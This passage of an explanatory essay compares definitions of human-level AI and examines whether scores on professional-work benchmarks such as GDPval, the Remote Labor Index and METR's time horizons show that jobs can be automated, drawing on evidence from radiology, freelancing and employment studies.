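Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s terms are the scores, and p determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti use nearly the same formula for an economy in which the scarcest task limits output. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another gets 50%, 30% and 18% under these three means. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, his figure for the ordinary average, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

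These lower numbers depend on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With the scores in the table, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%, but replacing zeros with 0.1% gives about 31%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two replacements. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, where different versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

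Fourati's formula is more useful for showing where an improvement would matter. He considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Based on the published scores, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean from about 15% to about 54%. Which average better describes the improvement depends on what the system is for, because memory matters little for answering a single question but a great deal for a month-long project.

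Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make a more basic criticism. They compare a human intelligence test on a language model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse. Psychologists establish what a test measures by studying people's answers, typically with a model like this:

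Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The score on question i, Xᵢ, equals a baseline αᵢ, plus the hidden ability ξ multiplied by a loading λᵢ, plus noise. The loading measures how strongly the question reflects the ability. To compare two groups, researchers need measurement invariance, meaning that members with equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they are in. Repeating a long number backwards is a good test of working memory in people because they have to hold the digits in mind. A short program can reverse a number of any length, but its perfect score is no evidence of how well it would do other tasks for which people use working memory.

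Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI. Their criticism is strongest against anyone who infers a general ability from a few questions, as an employer might reasonably do with a human applicant. That inference is risky for a machine, since GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for memory storage. The criticism is weaker against the ten-ability definition if one reads the score as a checklist of things the system can do, because a machine either remembers a name until the next day or does not. Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both papers, and their positions are compatible on this reading. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory of human abilities, which predates any argument about AGI, from the recent choices about how to adapt its tests to machines and weight them, which researchers should disclose.

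### All the capabilities of the human brain

In September 2026 Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI by its own researchers and others. According to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026), the launch essay, by Shane Legg, James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis had already said in February 2026 that his definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities, had never changed.

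Hassabis's definition mentions the brain but concerns only capabilities, so the machine doesn't have to work like a brain. It is still much stricter than the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. In an interview with CMSWire, Hassabis said that by all the capabilities "I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. The machine would have to come up with an important new mathematical conjecture, not just solve one. No individual person meets this standard, so a system could match a well-educated adult in every ability and still fall far short of it.

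*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure such a range. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these and bring the total to ten. The list omits processing speed, which has a 10% weight in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

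Burnell and colleagues would also give every test to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions as the machine. The system would then get a percentile for each faculty instead of a total score. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny because no sample covers the full human range. They tested no real systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

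Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a model that plays Tuesday's card game from its own notes would get credit for remembering it. They admit that, oddly, this makes a model count as more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is still probably the right choice for predicting what it will do in practice, since firms use models with their tools attached.

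### An equal ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defined intelligence instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some set of tasks, taking into account prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalise. His full formula averages over different possible courses of training. Without that step, it comes to this:

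intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is what the system already has that helps with the task. Experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when test situations differ so much from training situations that the simplest solution to the training examples would not be enough. Chollet measures all three by the length of computer programs. For instance, a system has a lot of prior knowledge if a short addition to what it already contains would let it do the task.

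Suppose a person and a program reach the same standard at the new card game, whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Both begin with 0.2 of prior knowledge, such as what a suit is and how taking turns works. The person needs 0.4 of experience, so her score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The program learns little from each hand, so it needs much the same information repeatedly, and its experience totals 2.8. Its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8), or 0.2. Although they play equally well, the person is five times as intelligent on this measure, at least for this task.

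The contrast is starker for addition, where a calculator has all its skill when it leaves the factory and learns nothing from use. After practising on a few dozen short sums, a child who has learned to add single digits and to carry can add two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added before.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. As a practical substitute, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that people gain very early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that neither people nor machines would start with an advantage.

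Prior knowledge is especially hard to assess in language models. A model learning a new card game has already trained on descriptions of more card games than any person could play. If all of that counts as prior knowledge, learning the new game quickly is less impressive. But a person also brings years of childhood experience and whatever evolution has built into the brain, and nobody knows how to measure that and a model's training on the same scale. Researchers who agree on everything a model can do may therefore still disagree about how efficiently it learns.

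Efficient learning is also different from continual learning, meaning improvement that lasts. One system might master the game in five hands but forget it overnight, while another might need fifty thousand hands but retain the skill permanently. The first would score higher on Chollet's formula, and the second on the memory-storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. An employee has to do both, since a recruit who needed thousands of examples, or who forgot each day's training by the next morning, would be of limited use.

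### The same process

A human-like machine has to reach its results the way people do, and whether it does depends on how detailed the comparison is. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, using a cash register as one of his examples. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition is the right way to combine prices: the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, and buying nothing costs nothing. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, which may be gears, transistors or neurons.

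A child doing sums on paper and an old mechanical register can be alike at the first two levels and different at the third. An electronic calculator that works in binary is like the child only at the first. Burnell and colleagues use Marr's distinction to explain why their ten faculties concern what a system accomplishes and leave open how.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set out what would make a program a model of a person's thinking. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The basic operations must match because a machine might do in one step what takes a person several. A calculator that adds correctly is at most weakly equivalent to a person who does.

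Researchers can't directly observe the algorithm a person uses, but they can try to infer it from how long the person takes and which mistakes they make. In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first-graders as they added single digits. For most sums, the time rose with the smaller number, as though the children started from the larger number and counted up. If so, 7 + 2 takes two counts and 5 + 4 takes four, although both answers are 9. A program that counts up in the same way would be a candidate for strong equivalence with these children, but not with most adults, who largely remember the answers. Even for simple addition, then, there is no single human process to copy. Matching times also wouldn't prove that a program uses the same process as a person, because a programmer could add delays to a calculator to produce those times.

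Subasioglu and Subasioglu favour a definition of AGI based on process. They propose that real intelligence needs several architectural features, including combined senses, built-in drives and a network of concepts that the system reorganises as it learns, but they acknowledge that they have no implemented system to report. They argue mainly on practical grounds that a definition based only on performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build, and do not rely on the argument that a machine without conscious experience merely imitates thought. Even if they are right, such guidance matters less to a forecaster, who needs a definition that makes clear whether AGI has been achieved.

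Whole-brain emulation is the limiting case of equal process. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate how its parts behave together, without first working out the algorithm that the person uses. If the simulation were accurate enough, it would run the same algorithm, even if nobody ever understood it. The hard part is knowing how much detail is enough. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small worm with 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The diagram alone did not let them predict how the worm would behave, because it did not record how strongly each connection acted or how the connections changed with experience.

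An emulation would learn the card game as its original would, making the same early mistakes, but only if it included the changes that learning makes to the brain. A simulation that left out those changes might be able to add but never remember a new rule. Even a perfect emulation would differ from its original at the lowest of Marr's levels, because it would run on computer chips.

### Whether people are a good standard

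All four notions use people as the standard, and some researchers consider this a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Yann LeCun, a co-author, is a leading critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. In the group's view, people are good at what evolution prepared them for, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and poor at most other things. An ordinary computer program can now easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, and they argue that he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it.

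Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general: an average educated adult can do a wide variety of things, and a person can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. These correspond closely to equal range and equal learning. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both reasons as circular, because generality is already defined by what people can do when it is used to conclude that people are general.

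Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They say the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these. For example, a patient person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and play chess just as well. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute the person would need about 380 years to match one second of its search.

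They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem concerns average performance over all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn. One system can still do better than another on nearly all the problems that actually arise. A person is plainly more general than a calculator, even if both are narrow compared with what is mathematically possible.

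The criticism is therefore mostly an objection to the word "general". Whether a machine has the human range of abilities is still a clear enough question even if that range is small, though it may not be the most important one. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This resembles Chollet's measure without the human standard, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important, which is as hard as deciding which work is economically valuable.

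### Which notions imply which others

The table applies the four notions to the two examples. Apart from the calculator, the cases are hypothetical.

| | Equal results at adding | Equal range | Equal ability to learn | Equal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pocket calculator** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **System with full marks in all ten abilities that needs 10,000 hands to learn the card game** | Yes | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
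| **Machine that learns as efficiently as a person, before anyone has taught it anything** | Not yet | Not yet | Yes | Not necessarily |
| **Program that adds by counting up, as a first-grader does** | Yes, compared with a first-grader | No | No | Yes, for addition only |
| **Accurate emulation of an adult brain, including how it changes** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A machine with equal range matches human results on everything in the list that defines the range, but not necessarily on anything outside it. Full marks in all ten abilities would not make a machine a competent bookkeeper, just as a well-educated adult is not one without training. Matching human results on one task does not show that a machine can match them across the rest of the range.

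Matching the human range of abilities implies matching human learning efficiency only if the list of abilities includes tests of learning that account for what the system already knew. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system retains new information, but not how much practice it needed to become skilled. Conversely, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person over everything people can learn would eventually acquire the human range, given suitable senses, teaching and time. A forecaster who expects such a machine in 2035 should therefore expect the full range somewhat later, though perhaps not much later if many copies can study different subjects and share what they learn.

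An identical process implies identical results, including the mistakes. Subasioglu and Subasioglu require only comparable processes, so they can still say that a human-like machine might perform badly. It could reason in roughly human steps but have a much poorer memory. Even with an identical process, the results match only where the machine uses that process. Counting up like a first-grader does not help a machine with the card game, but an emulation that shares every human process has the full range of human abilities, including the ability to learn.

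A machine can match people's results, range and learning without using the same process, since different algorithms can compute the same sums. If it also takes longer on the sums that people find hard, makes the same mistakes and improves at the same rate, fewer explanations fit and a human-like process becomes more plausible, though other processes remain possible. A forecaster who needs only the results doesn't need this evidence.

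## Does success on work tasks show that the work can be automated?

Forecasters who watch benchmarks often infer from a high score on professional tasks that machines could take over the profession. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, make this inference openly. If AI systems come to pass nearly all the tasks in their benchmark, they write, this would indicate that the systems can do the underlying professional work well enough for industry to adopt them. The argument from a score to an automated job needs four premises:

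- The tasks in the test represent the job.
- Work that graders approve is work that an employer or client could use.
- A system that can do the tasks one at a time can also do them together, as the job requires.
- Firms will adopt a system that can do the job.

A forecast about what machines could do doesn't need the premise about adoption, but a forecast about employment or growth does.

### Whether the tasks represent the job

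*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and were chosen because they have large total wages and consist mostly of work at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by human experts, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. Work by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was rated better than or equal to the expert's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached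 74% by February 2026.

These tasks leave out much of each job. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, so up to 40% of a job may fall outside the test. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, on a firm's own software or on talking to other people. Each prompt also contains everything the model needs to know, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

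*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers along with the client's brief and input files. The 240 projects range from architecture to animation and took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

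The best score is now much higher. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completes 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

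This test's omissions could bias its scores in either direction. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with the client or work in a team, and they accept that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. But they also left out back-end programming, because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. Programming is among the things AI does best, so the score may well be lower than it would be for remote work as a whole.

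*Agents' Last Exam* covers the widest range of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped develop it, contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. In June 2026 the strongest system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest. The average pass rate in the hardest tier, across all the common combinations of model and harness, was below 1%. The same GPT-5.5 system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work that an agent can do by typing commands.

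A program marks *Agents' Last Exam*, so every task must have a result that a program can check. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task that asks for a copy of a particular existing game. This requirement makes the marking more objective, but it removes the decisions about what to make, and those decisions may be what a client pays a designer for.

Training has a similar bias, since reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the result. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson finds it plausible that this is why AI has improved much faster in mathematics and coding than elsewhere, and he sees little sign that the gains have carried over to most other jobs. If he is right, the work that is easiest to benchmark is often also the easiest to train a model to do, so scores will tend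 to rise faster than ability at the rest of the job.

Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a test that restores some of the disorder of office work. It includes tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, along with many irrelevant files. The tasks take people only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The disorder may explain some of the difference, though the test's designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

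### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

In the autumn of 2025, one test seemed to show that AI was close to matching professionals, and the other that it could do almost none of their work. Both tests included GPT-5, so a difference in the systems tested does not explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the tasks** | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already done |
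| **Average time for a person** | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| **Typical output** | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, designs, audio |
| **What counts as success** | Graders rate the work as good as an expert's, or better | It is as good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
| **GPT-5, autumn 2025** | 39% | 1.7% |
| **Best system, autumn 2025** | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| **Later best score** | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

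The standards for success are too similar to explain a difference this large. Task length doesn't seem to explain it either. The freelance projects take people four times as long, and models did worse on the longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects doesn't fall as the human time rises, and may even rise slightly.

The content of the work probably explains most of the disagreement. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, the work language models are best prepared for. In the freelance projects, an agent might have to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds and animate its features. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' work to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted, with some overlap between these groups. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included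 reports, simple data visualisations, logos and sound effects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also attributes the disagreement to the content and context of the tasks.

The harness made some difference too. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents to take the freelance test had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. When the organisers gave later agents more time and software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. Neither test estimates the share of remote work that AI can do. GDPval shows that in 2025 a model could often write a good report when someone had specified it exactly, and the Remote Labor Index shows that it usually couldn't produce a good animation.

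### Whether approved work is usable

A model's work can lose a comparison and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 lost to a person. The most common rating was acceptable but not as good as the person's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample is typical, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use and nearly 2% would have been catastrophic. That failure rate may be tolerable for drafts of a sales presentation, but few hospitals would accept it for diagnoses.

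Because the failures don't announce themselves, somebody has to check all of the work, including the good work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect on speed by supposing that an expert asks the model for the work, reviews it and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time for the review, H the time the expert would have needed alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. On average H is 404 minutes and R is 109. GPT-5 needs only about 4.5 minutes, so it is 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checks anything. With the review, and with w at 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before.

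If w rose to 74%, the speed-up would be about 1.8. A model that never failed would give a speed-up of 3.6, as long as the expert kept spending 109 minutes on each review. If w is below about 28%, using the model wastes time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the expert slower. These estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would make the model look worse, and the time firms already spend reviewing people's work, which would make it look better.

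Checking will also become harder if the faults become harder to see. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a bathroom design with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older systems. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it is useful for following progress, but a forecaster who relied on its absolute scores would think AI could do almost three times as much of this work as it can.

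Even when the marking is reliable, how well an agent appears to do depends on which people it is compared with. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports a test in which agents and 55 people built financial models from the same materials. Finance students averaged 43.2 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3. The best agent scored 53.4, above the student average but below every one of the 12 senior analysts.

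### Whether a system can join the tasks together

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how well agents cope with longer work. METR records how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is one half. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is a length of human work, and the agent may need much more or much less time for the same task.

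A 50% chance of success is much too low for most employers, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. These values make b about 0.58, which would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes. METR did not measure the 95% horizon, and the data are thin at that end of the curve. Still, a model that can sometimes do half a day's work may be reliable only on much shorter pieces, and errors compound when a firm joins those pieces together.

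METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, it put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent passes nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. A correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

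Converting a horizon into a share of jobs would also be a mistake. The method is based on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety considers this accurate in some areas, such as coding, but found that the method fitted the freelance projects badly. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In a job that mixes both kinds of work, people may still be needed for the short tasks.

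### What has happened in workplaces

Programming is the occupation in which AI agents are most capable, so it is the fairest test of whether gains on tasks become gains in finished work. In a 2026 study, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. This is what one would expect from the weak-link argument if people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. The number of releases is a crude measure, though, because a release may contain more than it used to.

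Across business as a whole, the use of AI is spreading faster than its reported effect on profit. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax remained at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and the 37% doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a company that saved much more in 2026 than in 2025 would count the same in both years.

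Freelance platforms are a useful comparison because clients can adopt AI without reorganising anything, by doing a job themselves with a chatbot instead of posting it. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork, one of the largest platforms, has acknowledged a clear effect of AI on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. In 2025 the number of postings had already fallen in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Some of this decline may have other causes, but the losses are greatest where a chatbot would most easily replace a freelancer.

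The fall in small contracts is surprising given the Remote Labor Index, where half of the projects cost $200 or less and the best agent fails at most of them. Clients may be willing to accept work below a freelancer's standard, which would help explain the difference. Someone who needs a poster may be content with a worse one that is free, and can keep asking for changes until it is good enough, which the test doesn't allow. Freelancers could therefore lose work to AI even if agents score low on the Remote Labor Index.

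Other evidence suggests that the work is changing more than it is disappearing. In PYMNTS Intelligence's September 2026 survey, *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers reported more work than a year earlier and 15% reported less. Clients had asked 36.6% of them to repair or finish something AI had produced, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI and Upwork would both like this to be true of freelance work in general, so independent confirmation would be useful.

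The data on young employees are harder to interpret. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to show that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not. In their August 2026 update, they found that the young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. One objection is that the fall began around the time interest rates rose and technology companies slowed their hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they exclude technology companies.

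Studies of the whole labour market have found much smaller effects. Yale's Budget Lab concluded in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both results are consistent with the Stanford one, since a fall confined to young people in certain jobs would hardly show in totals for everybody. If AI did cause the fall, firms need fewer beginners because AI does some of the tasks beginners used to do, but they still employ people in these occupations, so the occupations have not been automated.

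### Radiology since 2016

Radiology provides the longest record of what happens after a machine does well on a profession's central task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would plainly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His case was reasonable, since reading scans is a digital task with plenty of examples to learn from and a fairly clear right answer. US regulators have since approved hundreds of programs for reading scans.

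Yet demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa (2025), in *The algorithm will see you now*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty, with an average income of $520,000 a year. Her explanations closely match the premises of the argument from scores to jobs. Many AI programs look for a single condition in a single kind of scan, so their tests did not represent the job. Programs that did well on test images often did worse at hospitals with different machines and patients. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let them work without a doctor. One study found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising examinations and teaching.

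Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In saying this he conceded the main point, because reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. But the case doesn't show that radiologists will always be necessary. The programs of that period were narrow, and a general agent that could read any scan, look up the patient's history and discuss the result with a surgeon could do much more of the remaining 64%.

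### Slow adoption or missing coordination

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed is normal for a new technology. In a 2025 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a capable system affects the economy only after companies turn it into useful products, train people to use them and reorganise the work, and after governments and professions settle the rules. These steps took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They note that even the Industrial Revolution brought average annual growth of less than 3%, and was remarkable because that growth lasted so long. They conclude that no announcement of AGI, however defined, would immediately affect the economy.

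Narayanan (2026) defended the same position after another year of rapid progress in *What will be left for us to work on*, a talk to AI researchers that July. He allowed for an exception if a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes the future unlike the past, but he did not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work.

The evidence from workplaces fits this account fairly well. Regulators and insurers slowed adoption in radiology, and the effects of AI have been easiest to see on freelance platforms, where clients had nothing to reorganise. But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because the best agent still fails at 84% of freelance projects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability is part of the problem. They expect even a much better version of 2025's models to fail badly at many real tasks, and they note that such a system could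 not learn new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it.

The economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and DeepMind's Shane Legg offered a different explanation in October 2026. They argue that competent agents won't transform the economy unless they can also coordinate with each other beyond a certain threshold. Much of the work in any firm is handing things from one person to another, as when a salesperson's promise becomes an engineer's specification and later an invoice. If agents can't do this dependably, people will still be needed at every handoff, however good each agent is at its own part.

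Coordination between AI agents could matter more than their individual competence. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each does its part correctly 99% of the time, and each of the nine hand-offs between them succeeds 90% of the time. The whole process then succeeds about 35% of the time. Making every agent perfect would raise this only to 39%, whereas improving the hand-offs to 99% would raise it to 83%. A firm might therefore gain very little from several years of better agents, and then a great deal from a modest improvement in how they work together. Narayanan and Kapoor instead describe a gradual change, because people and institutions have to adapt.

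Groups of agents have had mixed results so far. For the latest freelance tests, the Center for AI Safety found that results improved when it added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would. However, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from experiments that many agents working in parallel solve more problems in a given time but give quickly diminishing returns on harder ones. Naam asks whether more agents make a group more intelligent, while a firm mostly needs agents with different jobs to keep each other informed, so his evidence bears only indirectly on the threshold that Imas, Koh and Legg describe.

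### Whether the gap is only a lag

People who expect rapid automation reply that all this evidence describes agents that are already out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. In his newsletter *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the rise as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance projects. Reliability is also improving. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. Most of the studies of workplaces and employment cover years in which agents could do far less than they can now.

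The reply also addresses the comparison with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. A sufficiently capable agent, however, could use the same software and documents as the employee it replaced, and could do some of the reorganising itself. On this view, firms need complementary changes mainly because present agents are not good enough, and will need fewer as agents improve.

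However, some of the rise in the freelance score came from better conditions. For each project, the newest agents had up to 24 hours, professional software, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The median project's price is $200, so an agent that spent $150 on it would save the client only a quarter of the price, before the cost of checking the result. The price of a given level of performance has usually fallen quickly, but it hasn't yet in this case.

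The trend is also hard to extrapolate. The best score has grown by a factor of about 6.3, and growing by that factor again would bring it to about 100%. That could happen, since other benchmarks have gone from very low scores to very high ones within two years. But every agent so far has failed at the remaining projects, and some of these projects require abilities that have improved slowly, such as listening to music or judging how a moving image looks.

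In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us*, the economist Noah Smith considers it undeniable that AI is improving at every kind of mental work, yet he sees no significant disruption of employment and only decent growth in productivity. Some of the writers he discusses blame bottlenecks such as governance. Others suspect, more radically, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If they are right, better agents would not close the gap, because the economy would be limited mostly by things that more intelligence can't supply.

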